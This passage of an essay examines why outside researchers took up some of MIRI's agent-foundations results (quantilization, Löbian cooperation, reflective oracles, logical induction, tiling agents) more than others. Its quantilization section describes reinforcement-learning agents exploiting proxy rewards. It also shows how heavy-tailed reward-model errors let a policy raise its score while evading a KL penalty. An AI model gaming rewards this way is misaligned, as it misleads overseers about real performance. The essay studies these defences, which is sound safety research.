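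In most environments, an agent can't collect rewards by standing still. Sampling from the highest-scoring strategies wouldn't work there, because many of them may lead to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues defined a more general agent that samples among strategies with separate sources of reward. They proved a bound for this agent, but the agent needs far too much data and computation to be practical. They left open how to make it efficient, extend it to infinitely many states and adjust its threshold automatically.

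This is an outside extension, with new theorems and an experiment. Taylor commented on the work but wasn't an author. Everitt and colleagues derived their main bound using only a uniform base distribution, a threshold and a page of algebra.

### Carey's three games

Carey, by then at Oxford, had earlier worked at MIRI, so his paper is weaker evidence of outside interest. It tests quantilization on harder tasks with human demonstrations. In each one, the agent's proxy differs from the performance he wanted:

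| Task | Recordings | Proxy | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | how far right the car is | finishing quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | how far a one-legged robot leans forward | staying up and moving forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | score in the game | score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball |

Carey trained neural networks to imitate only the recordings that scored highest on the proxy, with q as low as 0.01. He compared them with networks that imitated all the recordings and with reinforcement learning agents that maximized the proxy. The maximizers exploited loopholes in the proxy, so the car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player kept the ball bouncing between two bumpers.

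The quantilizers beat the maximizers on true performance in all three tasks. Only the Hopper agent with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Video Pinball is the only task where the theoretical guarantee applies, because trapping the ball can only lower true performance. The experiments therefore support quantilizing over maximizing, but they don't show that quantilizing usually improves on imitation. This may be partly because a network that learns from a few recordings only approximates a quantilizer.

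In *When to use quantilization*, a post from the same year, Carey called quantilization one of the best innovations in AI safety so far and said the field had paid it little attention. Training a real quantilizer remains difficult, and a commenter on Forethought's newsletter who was proposing a different kind of cautious AI called it an open problem.

### A tidier definition

Taylor and Carey let the designer order tied actions arbitrarily. Alexander Turner's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) removes this arbitrary choice by having actions tied at the cutoff share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities. The same formula appears in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Suppose q is 0.1, the best action has a base probability of 0.04, and two actions with base probabilities of 0.06 and 0.12 tie for second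 place. The best action gets 0.04/0.1 = 0.4. The other two share the remaining 0.6 in the ratio 1 to 2, so they get 0.2 and 0.4.

The formula made quantilizers one case in a general theory of decision-makers that can be redirected by changing their goals. Taylor defined quantilizers because she wanted a safer kind of agent, whereas the 2022 paper used her definition to examine which kinds of agent tend to seek power.

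By contrast, *MONA* (2025) only mentions quantilization, describing it in a single sentence as one of the alternatives to its own method of preventing reward hacking (getting a high reward in ways the designers didn't intend).

### Best-of-n sampling and KL penalties

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so it comes with a base distribution. Developers often want answers that score higher on a reward model, a program trained to predict people's ratings, without departing too far from the original model. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n answers from the model and keep the one with the highest score.

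Best-of-n has the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer. It can give an answer only if that answer is among the n samples. Each sample is answer a with probability D(a), so a appears at least once with probability at most n × D(a). The harm bound therefore holds with n in place of 1/q. With n = 100, an answer with a base probability of 1 in 100,000 is again chosen with probability at most 1 in 1,000.

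KL divergence is the usual measure of how far a new distribution P has moved from D. It is the average of ln(P(a)/D(a)) over answers drawn from P. If there are no ties and no single answer has much probability, a quantilizer multiplies the probability of every answer it keeps by 1/q, so its KL divergence is ln(1/q). Under the same conditions, the KL divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| | Quantilizer, q = 1/100 | Best-of-100 |
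|---|---|---|
| Largest possible increase in an answer's probability | 100 times | 100 times |
| Chance of an answer outside the top 1% | 0 | 37% |
| Average share of base answers it beats on score | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| KL divergence | 4.61 | 3.62 |

The quantilizer scores slightly higher than best-of-100 with the same guarantee, because it is optimal for that guarantee. Best-of-100 stays closer to the base model on average because it sometimes returns an answer outside the top 1%. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post, called best-of-n a simpler method that is almost as good.

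Developers can also train the model itself to get high scores, with a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the original model. This limits how far the model departs from the original on average, but doesn't cap how much more likely any single answer can become. For example, a model with a KL divergence of 3.62 could give an answer whose base probability was 1 in 100,000 as much as 37% of the time. Best-of-100 has the same divergence and gives that answer at most 0.1% of the time. *MONA* makes the related criticism that KL divergence has no direct connection with how dangerous an action is.

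### When these limits fail

Whether a KL penalty works depends on how large the reward model's errors are on very rare answers. Suppose an answer with a base probability of e^(−L) can have a score that is too high by L². With L = 10,000, a model could give this answer one time in a million and otherwise behave exactly as before. Its KL divergence from the base model would be about 0.01, and its average score would rise by 100. With L = 1,000,000 and one answer in a billion, the divergence would be about 0.001 and the score would rise by 1,000. If L keeps growing and the model gives the answer less and less often in this way, the average score rises without limit while the penalty shrinks toward zero.

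Statisticians call such errors heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. If errors grew only in proportion to L, a strong enough penalty would cancel the gain. Quantilization and best-of-n prevent the trick by capping how much each answer's probability can rise. An answer with a base probability of e^(−10,000) stays practically impossible even when made 100 times more likely. But answers may still reach the top 1% mostly because of errors, in which case quality improves little.

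Even when the score correlates with true quality, choosing the highest-scoring answer can give a bad result, as the example with three answers shows. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) therefore examines what happens to the goal as one keeps only cases with increasingly high proxy values. In the best case, the proxy and the goal remain correlated and the goal approaches its maximum. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and in the strong form it falls to its minimum. Answer C is an example of the strong form, despite the initial correlation of 0.88.

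Knowing the typical size of the errors gives a tighter bound. If the reward model's squared error averages ε² over the base distribution, the average error of a quantilizer's choices is at most ε/√q. For q = 1/100, that is a factor of 10 rather than 100. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) reports that the loss from best-of-n can grow similarly, roughly in proportion to √n. The chosen answer scores at least as well as a random one with probability n/(n + 1). Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises this success rate from 99% to 99.99%, but can make the loss about ten times as large. The success rate of the paper's alternative method levels off below 100%, however many samples it draws.

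*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives a practical way to choose how hard to optimize. Its method, which extends HedgeTune (2025), checks a small number of answers against a more trustworthy "gold" reward and uses the results to adjust its settings. A designer could choose q in the same way. Doing so requires someone who can recognize a bad answer, and a small sample will probably miss a disaster that happens once in 100,000 answers.

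### Common descent or separate invention?

These methods do the same job as quantilization, but the dates don't support crediting Taylor with inspiring them. She published her first post on quantilizers in September 2015, according to the list on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page. Engineers working on speech recognition and translation had been choosing the best of several candidates by a second score long before that. Trust region policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm from early 2015, already limited KL divergence to keep each new strategy close to the last.

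Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Reflective Oracles* with Taylor, also co-wrote an influential paper on training language models to summarize text from human feedback. He could have brought the idea to that work, but having worked with Taylor isn't evidence that he did.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) cites Taylor's paper, so some researchers in the area knew of it, but a 2024 citation isn't evidence of where methods already in use came from. Carey wrote in 2019 that, as far as he knew, all published ways of combining imitation with reinforcement learning used weighted sums of the two, and that nobody had designed them to deal with errors in the reward. He also found that Nikhil Mishra, Pieter Abbeel and Igor Mordatch had independently arrived at essentially the same method as quantilization in 2017, which they used for planning with a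 learned model of the world. Their proxy was the model's prediction of how well a plan would work.

A small body of work, by Everitt and colleagues, Carey, and Turner, uses Taylor's definition of quantilization directly. A much larger body of work studies how to keep a model close to a base model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats limits on how far a model may drift as one of the main defenses against reward hacking. The popularity of this approach shows that Taylor had found an important problem and a natural solution, but it isn't evidence of her influence.

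The commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* thought the important part of her work was the optimality theorem rather than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy. Carey extended that theorem to other kinds of hidden reward. Developers who use best-of-n or a KL penalty don't need the theorem and can work for years without hearing of quantilizers.

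## Which features of the results best account for the difference in uptake?

Easy mathematics does not seem to explain why outsiders took up some results sooner than others. Quantilization is the easiest of the five results to learn, and Everitt and colleagues extended it the year after Taylor's paper. Tiling agents are much harder, but Weaver replied to that draft after six months, sooner than outsiders took up any of the other results.

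Three features could affect uptake besides the mathematics a newcomer needs: whether the result belongs to an existing academic field, whether someone has stated open problems, and how small a new piece of work can be and still be worth publishing.

| Result | Prerequisites | Existing field | Stated open problems | Smallest publishable step | Outside extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling agents | Löb's theorem, mathematical logic | none for agents that build successors | many in 2013, mostly broad | usually a whole agent design | Weaver applied his own theory to the problem |
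| Löbian cooperation | Löb's theorem, provability logic | program equilibrium | five broad ones in 2014, specific ones in 2022 | the result of one match | Duclaux and colleagues settled matches under the original rules |
| Reflective oracles | computability, fixed points, Bayesian learning | learning in games, theory of AIXI | grain of truth, from 1993 | a known theorem for a new kind of agent | Meulemans and colleagues proved new theorems and designed a rival oracle |
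| Logical induction | formal arithmetic, time bounds, limits | philosophy of probability, without an agreed standard | a few broad ones in 2016 | a new criterion or market | Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh built a different market |
| Quantilization | probability, expected values | reinforcement learning | three from Everitt and colleagues in 2017 | one changed assumption, or a small experiment | Everitt and colleagues proved a bound and tested it |

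None of the five results has had many outside extensions, so the kind of extension is more informative than the number. Outsiders largely kept the original definitions for Löbian cooperation, reflective oracles and quantilization, and used them to prove more results. They changed the definitions or brought their own method when they extended logical induction and tiling agents.

This pattern is recent. By the end of 2024, teams without any original authors or MIRI researchers seem to have extended only tiling agents, logical induction and quantilization. Only mixed teams had extended Löbian cooperation and reflective oracles. Someone who compared the five results then could have drawn almost the opposite conclusion from the same features.

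### Citation counts

There seems to be no published comparison of citation counts for all five results from one database on one date. The nearest thing is a collection of AI safety research with Google Scholar citation counts, which Riedel and Deibel announced in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020). They aimed for complete coverage only of work that safety organizations produced from 2016 onwards, about 360 items. That period includes logical induction and quantilization, but the other three results are older. The counts also predate the main outside work on Löbian cooperation and reflective oracles.

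A current citation count would still be hard to interpret, because it would mix mentions with uses. The single sentence about quantilization in *MONA* adds as much to Taylor's total as a paper that proves a new theorem about quantilizers. Riedel and Deibel warn that citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper. Their software also collects citation totals without dates, so it can't show whether interest rose after a particular event.

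The citation total also depends on which version one looks up. Garrabrant and colleagues revised their long preprint four times between 2016 and 2020, and the short conference paper has a separate record. Someone who uses reflective oracles might cite the paper on game theory, the one on AIXI or the one on the grain of truth. Adding the counts together would include some users twice, and using only one count would miss others.

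### Löbian cooperation and tiling agents

Both results depend on Löb's theorem, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who wrote the tiling draft, also worked on Löbian cooperation. In their announcement, Barasz and colleagues traced their paper to a MIRI workshop in April 2013, apparently the same one at which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined the tiling draft. Neither the subject a newcomer had to learn nor the place and time of the work can therefore explain why outsiders later treated the two results so differently.

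The same theorem is easier to use with modal agents than with the tiling constructions, because a reader can work out a match between modal agents by filling in a row of worlds, without writing a proof in arithmetic. This helps with teaching, and a defender of prerequisites could point to it, but it doesn't explain the main outside extension. Duclaux and colleagues worked on programs with limited proof search, where this shortcut isn't available, and their proofs were long and difficult.

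Whether a field was already working on the problem explains more of the difference. Barasz and colleagues filed their preprint under game theory, where people already knew that Tennenholtz's program was limited because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Several groups tried to fix this. One replaced the comparison of source code with conditions that a model checker, a tool for verifying programs, can test, and Oesterheld used simulation. Barasz and colleagues' FairBot addressed the same problem, so a game theorist could see what it improved without caring about MIRI's reasons for inventing it.

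Tiling agents had no comparable audience. Logicians knew Löb's theorem well, but they weren't looking for a theory of agents that approve their successors. In *Agent foundations*, Altair notes that under the usual picture of mathematics, axioms and theorems don't have to reflect anything in reality. A logician can therefore accept a theorem about successors without believing that it applies to trust, but then the theorem has to be interesting as logic. Weaver is the exception partly because he had already developed a logic that applied to it.

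The tiling result is also harder to extend in small steps, because a tiling theorem usually requires a complete agent design, whereas a match between two programs is a self-contained question. Even people who care about tiling have moved away from the 2013 definitions. In the discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, one participant had "lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling" because probabilistic results seemed strong enough and their solutions looked less suspicious. An outsider who had spent years improving the original constructions might have found that few people still wanted them.

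Löbian cooperation had both an existing field and small questions for outside researchers to work on, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered more. But the comparison shows that prerequisites alone can't explain the difference in uptake.

### Reflective oracles and quantilization

Jessica Taylor helped invent reflective oracles and introduced quantilizers. dblp, a database of computer science publications, lists both her quantilizer paper and the grain of truth paper under 2016. Early users of both ideas, Leike and Everitt, were at the Australian National University. The two results differ mainly in their mathematics and the fields they entered.

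Quantilization needs far less mathematics, and it reached an independent team sooner, in 2017 rather than 2025. It can also be extended in very small steps. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey relaxes Taylor's assumption that the proxy leaves out only harms and keeps the rest of the setup, so Taylor's original problem becomes a special case.

But only a few researchers continued from there. Reflective oracles have had fewer users, but those users have built more on one another's work. Wyeth and colleagues corrected and completed the 2016 result, and Meulemans and colleagues extended it to a different kind of agent.

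The availability of substitutes probably explains much of the difference in uptake. Many more researchers could have used quantilizers, because reinforcement learning is a large field, but they already had easy ways to keep a system near trusted behaviour, such as KL penalties and best-of-n sampling. Researchers who wanted a large class of strategies with a grain of truth had no comparable alternative. A link to a busy field may therefore not increase uptake much if the field already has methods that do most of what the result offers.

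### Reflective oracles and logical induction

Logical induction and reflective oracles both rely on fixed points, and Taylor is an author of both results. Logical induction also had the advantage of addressing an older problem, since I. J. Good raised the problem of logical omniscience in 1950, more than forty years before Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

The grain of truth problem was more precisely defined. Kalai and Lehrer had proved what follows if players' beliefs meet a certain condition, so anyone proposing a class of strategies could check whether it met that condition. Wyeth and colleagues could identify exactly which parts of the problem the 2016 paper had failed to solve, and this gave them a definite next task.

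For the problem of logical omniscience, earlier researchers had a list of seventeen properties that no method can have all at once. A reader who cares about the properties that logical inductors lack can accept every theorem in *Logical Induction* and still think the problem is open. In 2026, Mercier and colleagues could therefore ask for computable probabilities over arithmetic without comparing their work with logical inductors.

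Garrabrant and colleagues listed their preprint under artificial intelligence, two branches of logic, and probability. Many people could find it there, but it didn't fill a definite gap in any of these fields. Even number theorists, who estimate the chances of statements they can't prove, already have rules of thumb that give actual numbers for particular problems. A logical inductor covers every arithmetical sentence, but it doesn't guarantee a good probability for any one of them by a known date.

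Logical induction was ahead of reflective oracles in one respect, since the independent paper from Warwick came out in 2024, a year before the Google paper on reflective oracles. But the Warwick paper offered an alternative to logical induction, while the Google researchers also used the original oracle unchanged.

### Did lists of open problems bring in outsiders?

The dates for Löbian cooperation allow a rough test. In their announcement, Barasz and colleagues promised to outline the "(many) open questions that remain", and their 2014 paper ended with five open questions. The next major theorem, by Critch at MIRI, concerned limited proof search, which was not one of the five. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium*, which first appeared in 2018, belongs to the same field but doesn't use Löb's theorem.

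The first clear outside extension of Löbian cooperation came four years after Critch, Dennis and Russell published their 2022 list, when Duclaux and colleagues answered three of the problems on it. The 2014 list seems to have produced nothing comparable in eight years, which suggests that the wording of a problem matters. To answer "Is there a sensible definition of the best modal agent?", a researcher has to invent a definition and then persuade others to accept it, whereas others can check an answer to "What happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD?", at least once someone has chosen a formal system.

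The 2022 list still does not fully explain the uptake. Duclaux and colleagues also had proof software and language models that could write most of the code for it, and their interest in game theory gave them a reason to read the list.

Other lists of open problems prompted even less outside work. MIRI released the tiling draft in a series devoted to open problems. Weaver soon answered the yes-or-no question, but the broader questions didn't lead to a continuing line of outside work. Everitt and colleagues ended their paper with three open problems about quantilizing agents, but Carey's main theorems two years later dealt with another question.

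Hutter published a list that included the grain of truth problem six years before reflective oracles existed. The list doesn't seem to have led anyone to invent them, since Fallenstein and colleagues started from a different question. It helped afterwards, because people who worked on AIXI could see at once what the oracles were for. None of these lists was enough by itself to attract outsiders to a result.

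### What makes a problem "do-able"

Sociologists have studied how scientists choose problems in laboratories, where the consequences of a bad choice are easier to see. In a 1987 study of cancer research, Joan Fujimura called a problem "do-able" if scientists could make three levels of work fit together. They had to be able to carry out the experiment, it had to suit the rest of their laboratory's work, and colleagues and sponsors had to want the result. On this view, scientists make a problem do-able by organizing their work, and the same problem may be do-able for one group and not another.

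A theorem has no laboratory, but the same levels apply. Someone must be able to prove it, it must fit their other research, and somebody must want to read it. Fujimura's account then predicts the following for the five results:

- Quantilization should spread quickly, because the proofs are short, a student can run the experiments, and reinforcement learning conferences provide an audience.
- Löbian cooperation should attract game theorists once someone has broken it into questions they can finish.
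- Reflective oracles should attract a few specialists, mainly those who already work on AIXI or learning in games.
- Logical induction should attract fewer, since it's hard to extend and fits few people's existing research.
- Tiling agents should appeal only to someone who already has suitable tools, as Weaver did.

These predictions fit the dates well, except that few people continued with quantilization. The fit isn't very strong evidence, because almost any paper looks doable once it has been published. A fairer test would have required someone to write down the predictions in 2016.

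Fujimura (1988) argued more specifically that so many laboratories moved into one area of cancer research because they could adopt a package that combined a theory with the techniques for testing it. The theory attributed cancer to oncogenes (genes that can make a cell cancerous), and the techniques used recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources).

One explanation for the difference is that outside researchers take up a technique if it solves problems they already have. Reflective oracles fit this explanation best, and it accounts for their uptake better than the length or difficulty of the proofs does. A researcher with a theory of some learning agent can give that agent access to the oracle and then try to prove what happens when it meets others like itself. Löbian cooperation combines the theory of program equilibrium with a method of proof that works for many pairs of programs.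 Logical induction also has a reusable method, the argument from a profitable trader, but Garrabrant and colleagues had already used it to prove most of the properties people wanted.

### Safe projects and risky ones

The largest relevant data set comes from chemistry and medicine. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, used 6,455,756 abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. They built a network of chemicals, linking two if they appeared in the same article. A later article could repeat a known link, connect two known chemicals for the first time, or "jump" by introducing a new chemical.

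Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of links were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% were jumps. These shares hardly changed, even though possible new links went from 22 times as many as known ones to 188 times as many. Most of the possible links may be worthless, but this pattern suggests that a growing supply of unanswered questions does not by itself make scientists pursue them. The lists of open problems in agent foundations also seem not to have been enough to make researchers work on them.

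Foster and colleagues also compared how many citations articles received in their first three years. Articles that only repeated known links averaged 8.38, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. If a repeat project leads to a publication 80% of the time, a project with a new link would have to succeed 61% of the time to earn as many citations on average, and one with a new chemical 52%. Foster and colleagues doubted that risky projects succeed that often, so a scientist who only wanted citations should usually choose the repeat project.

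A 2015 study in the *American Sociological Review* found that winners of 137 prizes took risks more often than other scientists, and suggested that the chance of exceptional recognition explains why anyone takes them. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), an account of the study, gives the example of a young researcher who must publish often and therefore prefers incremental experiments.

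By this account, Löbian cooperation and quantilization should have drawn the most follow-up work, because a researcher can add a match or change an assumption. Logical induction and tiling agents should have drawn little, because a follow-up result often needs a new criterion or a new agent. Reflective oracles should fall in between, since connecting them to AIXI and to Kalai and Lehrer's theorem was riskier than repeating a known argument but offered a larger reward.

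The prediction is right about logical induction and tiling agents. It doesn't explain why Löbian cooperation had no independent extension until 2026, or why so few people continued with quantilization. One difficulty is that a project is safe only if there is an established literature to add to. A biochemist who studies a familiar pair of chemicals can expect editors and reviewers to recognize the topic, but a mathematician who works out the result of one more match between two programs may have only a handful of interested readers.

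The comparison is also loose. Foster and colleagues could see only projects that ended in publication, and two chemicals can appear in the same abstract even when the article contains nothing important about their relationship. Proving a theorem under a weaker assumption is also not quite the same as repeating a chemical link. The data support the general claim that researchers prefer safe steps, but can't show how large a step is in agent foundations.

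### Five cases and changing tools

Comparing pairs of these five results cannot fully separate the effects of the four features. Even if each feature could only be present or absent, there would be sixteen possible combinations. The features also tend to occur together. An established field, for example, provides standard questions, which make small papers possible.

Hindsight makes it harder to judge how large the smallest publishable step was. In 2014 someone might have called it large, because Barasz and colleagues listed broader problems and treated limited proof search as routine. A single match seems the natural unit of work now that Duclaux and colleagues have settled the one between DUPOC and CUPOD. Failed attempts are also invisible, so a result that ten outsiders tried and failed to extend looks the same as one that nobody attempted.

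New tools, especially language models, are also reducing the work needed to extend a result. Without language models, few research groups could have spared the time to write a Lean formalization as long as the one by Duclaux and colleagues. Such tools might help most with tiling agents and logical induction, whose proofs are long or delicate. If outsiders soon begin to extend these two results while keeping their definitions, the difficulty of the mathematics probably mattered more than it now appears to. If they instead use the tools mainly for more work on Löbian cooperation and reflective oracles, the explanation based on existing fields will look stronger.

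### Ranking the four features

A link to an existing field holds up best under these tests, provided the field has an exact problem and no easier way to solve it. Löbian cooperation and reflective oracles both had such a link, and outside researchers kept their definitions. Tiling agents had no existing field to link to, and the field linked to logical induction had no agreed standard. Quantilization fits only because of the condition that there is no easier solution, which calls for caution because the condition was added to explain that case. Still, the relevant fields existed before the MIRI papers, so later interest in the papers can't have created them.

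The next most important feature is room for small steps, which helps explain why logical induction has had few direct successors and why tiling has been so hard to continue. But small steps often exist because others have already built on the result. Critch, Dennis and Russell created many of them for Löbian cooperation with their 2022 list, and the extension of reflective oracles that Meulemans and colleagues called minimal was possible only because others had done the harder work in 2015 and 2016. Room for small steps also doesn't guarantee a large following, as quantilization shows.

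Stated open problems rank third. They helped when a question was specific and reached people who already had a reason to answer it, as with Weaver in 2013 and Duclaux and colleagues in 2026. Broad questions had little visible effect, even when MIRI published them as an invitation to outsiders.

Of these features, prerequisites are the worst explanation of which results outsiders extended. Löbian cooperation and tiling agents share their most important prerequisite but differed in uptake, and reflective oracles are harder than quantilization but have had more cumulative work. Prerequisites better explain who extended the results. Weaver was a logician, Hutter had spent years on AIXI, and Everitt and colleagues needed little beyond the ordinary mathematics of reinforcement learning.

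## Could people, funding and publication policy account for it instead?

A rival explanation is that the spread of a result depends more on what its authors do than on how good it is. On this view, a result spreads when one of its authors takes a university post, gives students problems based on it, and publishes in journals that specialists read. Few people will build on it if the authors stay at a small nonprofit or move on to other work.

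MIRI's history may explain why outsiders extended so little of its work. It was outside academia, depended on donations, later kept much of its research private, and finally stopped supporting its agent foundations team. But most of this affected all five results alike, so it doesn't explain why outsiders extended some more than others.

### The 2016 reviews

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on risks from advanced AI, reviewed MIRI's research before deciding how much to give. MIRI submitted four papers and one unpublished result. The reviewers were seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four of Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers.

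Paul Christiano, one of the advisers, had co-written two of the five agent foundations results. Partly to avoid a conflict of interest, Open Philanthropy asked for recent work, mainly by newer staff. Logical induction was therefore the only one of the five results under review, and the outside academics never saw it. MIRI had not written it up yet and asked for confidentiality, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy program officer, heard a presentation of it.

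Three of the papers dealt with logical uncertainty: *Inductive Coherence*, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, and *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Kosoy. The fourth was Fallenstein and Kumar's work on the proof checker HOL. Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared it to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000, partly because it was unsure of its own judgement.

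One outside reviewer thought MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The reviewer liked the general area but not the particular problems. Another complained that *Asymptotic Convergence* introduced a new framework, with unclear notation, when specialists already had a suitable one. Soares admitted the notation was stranger than necessary, because MIRI's researchers "aren't natives to this subfield". But he said the usual simplifications would have made the work irrelevant to the problem they wanted to solve.

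Before the reviews came in, Soares wrote down how likely he thought outside reviewers were to call each paper good. The table gives his estimates and what Open Philanthropy later reported.

| Paper | Chance of "good" | Reported verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | unimpressive |
| Fallenstein and Kumar on HOL | 10% | technically impressive |
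| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | unimpressive |
| Leike and colleagues on the grain of truth | 40% or more | not reviewed |

MIRI had also put forward the grain of truth paper. Soares thought of *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as one result, but Open Philanthropy counted them separately, which apparently left no room for the grain of truth paper among the five. Soares expected outsiders to be most impressed by a solution to a problem that game theorists already had, which fits the explanation based on existing fields. His forecast is weak evidence, though, because he was wrong about the paper on HOL.

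### What the grants could and couldn't do

According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), a very positive review of logical induction was a main reason for a much larger grant a year later, $3.75 million over three years. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher whom the field generally regarded as outstanding, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance, but it now saw a stronger case that the research might prove extremely valuable.

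The earlier reviewers had read two forerunners of logical induction. *Inductive Coherence* describes a method for assigning probabilities that respect logical relationships, so that claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* describes a method that learns from patterns, such as how often a digit has appeared. Soares agreed that neither paper was compelling alone. He was interested in the fact that the simple ways of achieving the two goals seemed incompatible, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

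Outsiders judged logical induction the most favourably, and it helped MIRI get two and a half times as much funding per year, yet it has had few direct successors. Experts can admire a theorem without having any use for it. The funding also couldn't directly produce outside extensions, because MIRI planned to spend most of it on its own staff.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2.65 million over two years. MIRI planned to spend some of it on a summer fellows program, internships and workshops for computer scientists. These could have brought in new people, but the grant was for general support and didn't favour any of the five results.

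A prize for a precise question, such as one about tiling agents, could have changed which result outsiders worked on, but the 2016 grant was much too small to pay for a prize program. Soares told Open Philanthropy that year that once MIRI had a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, any further money would go into prizes for open technical questions. MIRI wanted $5 million for them.

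Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers reluctant to work on AI risk, for fear of being associated with MIRI. That fear could have reduced interest in all five results, but it would have mattered less to a logician or game theorist who could use a theorem without mentioning AI risk.

### Are outside papers the right measure?

In 2017 Dewey gave his own assessment of what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", the attempt to describe good reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. This work includes logical uncertainty and trust in successors, but not quantilization. Dewey had spent about 100 hours studying the agenda for the earlier review.

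Dewey gave this research about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, assuming it matured and researchers did little other work on alignment. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for other approaches, such as training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

One of his reasons was that the work had fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than he would expect if it were very promising. He thought MIRI's distance from academia and its unusual style explained only part of this. The reviewers had generally understood what the papers were about. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley had also taken up other topics that MIRI had proposed, including corrigibility. If MIRI's reputation were the main obstacle, it should have held those topics back too.

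But Dewey blamed social dynamics and poor communication, rather than the quality of the work, for MIRI's decision theory having few advocates among professional philosophers. He thought the theory was a significant step forward, largely because a few philosophers who had examined it carefully thought so.

MIRI's defenders object to the measure. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) wrote that machine learning researchers "aren't running around using logical induction" and that nobody had meant them to. He described MIRI's aim as "deconfusion", learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten, he wrote, he was confused about how infinity plus eight could still be infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 had been. By twenty he no longer was, because later mathematicians had worked out better concepts. Similarly, there was once no theory of how to assign sensible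 probabilities to mathematical facts, and now there was one. That mattered more to him than any particular theorem in the logical induction paper.

Yudkowsky made a related argument in comments that Soares published with his reply to the reviewers. He thought most of the benefit came from stating problems clearly enough for people to see they were open. He took a solution that looked hard as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around", and he expected the ideas that eventually worked to have a core of about three paragraphs. By that standard, the short proof that two FairBots cooperate looks better than the fifty pages of proofs behind logical induction.

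This is a good reply to the claim that a result was worthless because few people extended it. But Soares and Yudkowsky also expected clear ideas to spread. Soares compared MIRI's unfinished work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, whose intuitions about electromagnetism became much easier for others to use once James Clerk Maxwell had put them into a few equations. He wrote that clear concepts can serve as foundations for other scientists' work. Yudkowsky hoped that simple ideas would win over future graduate students. On their account, then, outside papers are a late sign of success, and ten years may be too early to expect them.

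A simpler explanation from critics is that the work had little to do with how people build AI. Open Philanthropy's advisers broadly agreed that it was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. One adviser cared less about how a reasoner behaves in the limit than about whether a particular system behaves reasonably. That adviser's example of better research was double Q-learning, which corrects ordinary Q-learning's tendency to overestimate how good a situation is. Soares thought such work was worthwhile but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

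Doubts about relevance probably kept many machine learning researchers away, and may explain why there are so few extensions overall. These doubts are also consistent with the early interest in quantilization. They don't explain why outsiders kept the definitions of Löbian cooperation and reflective oracles, since neither is any closer to ordinary machine learning than logical induction is. The people who extended those two results had reasons from game theory or the theory of AIXI.

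### Private research

The same 2018 post announced that most of MIRI's new results would stay private unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Soares's reasons included the time that explaining half-finished ideas took away from research and the risk that insights into alignment would also help others build more powerful AI. Researchers also reported that they could think more freely when they didn't have to worry about that risk.

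He expected substantial drawbacks, including more difficulty recruiting and less outside feedback. He also listed the loss of benefits to other researchers, but said he wasn't very worried about it. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, who thought the step was useful "if only so that it generates data" about its consequences.

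All five results had already been public for at least two years, so the policy could only hold back later work on them. Soares said that he, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky had come up with the ideas behind the private research. At least one of the three had co-written every result except quantilization. Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, who had both co-written the Löbian cooperation result, moved to private work, but outsiders still proved new theorems with its original programs.

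MIRI also kept doing some agent foundations research in public. In the spring before the announcement, its newsletters listed new write-ups on quantilal control and on reflective oracles with limited resources. In a fundraising post after the new policy, MIRI recommended Garrabrant's fixed-point exercises to newcomers. These exercises teach a technique behind both logical induction and reflective oracles, so they can't explain why the two fared differently.

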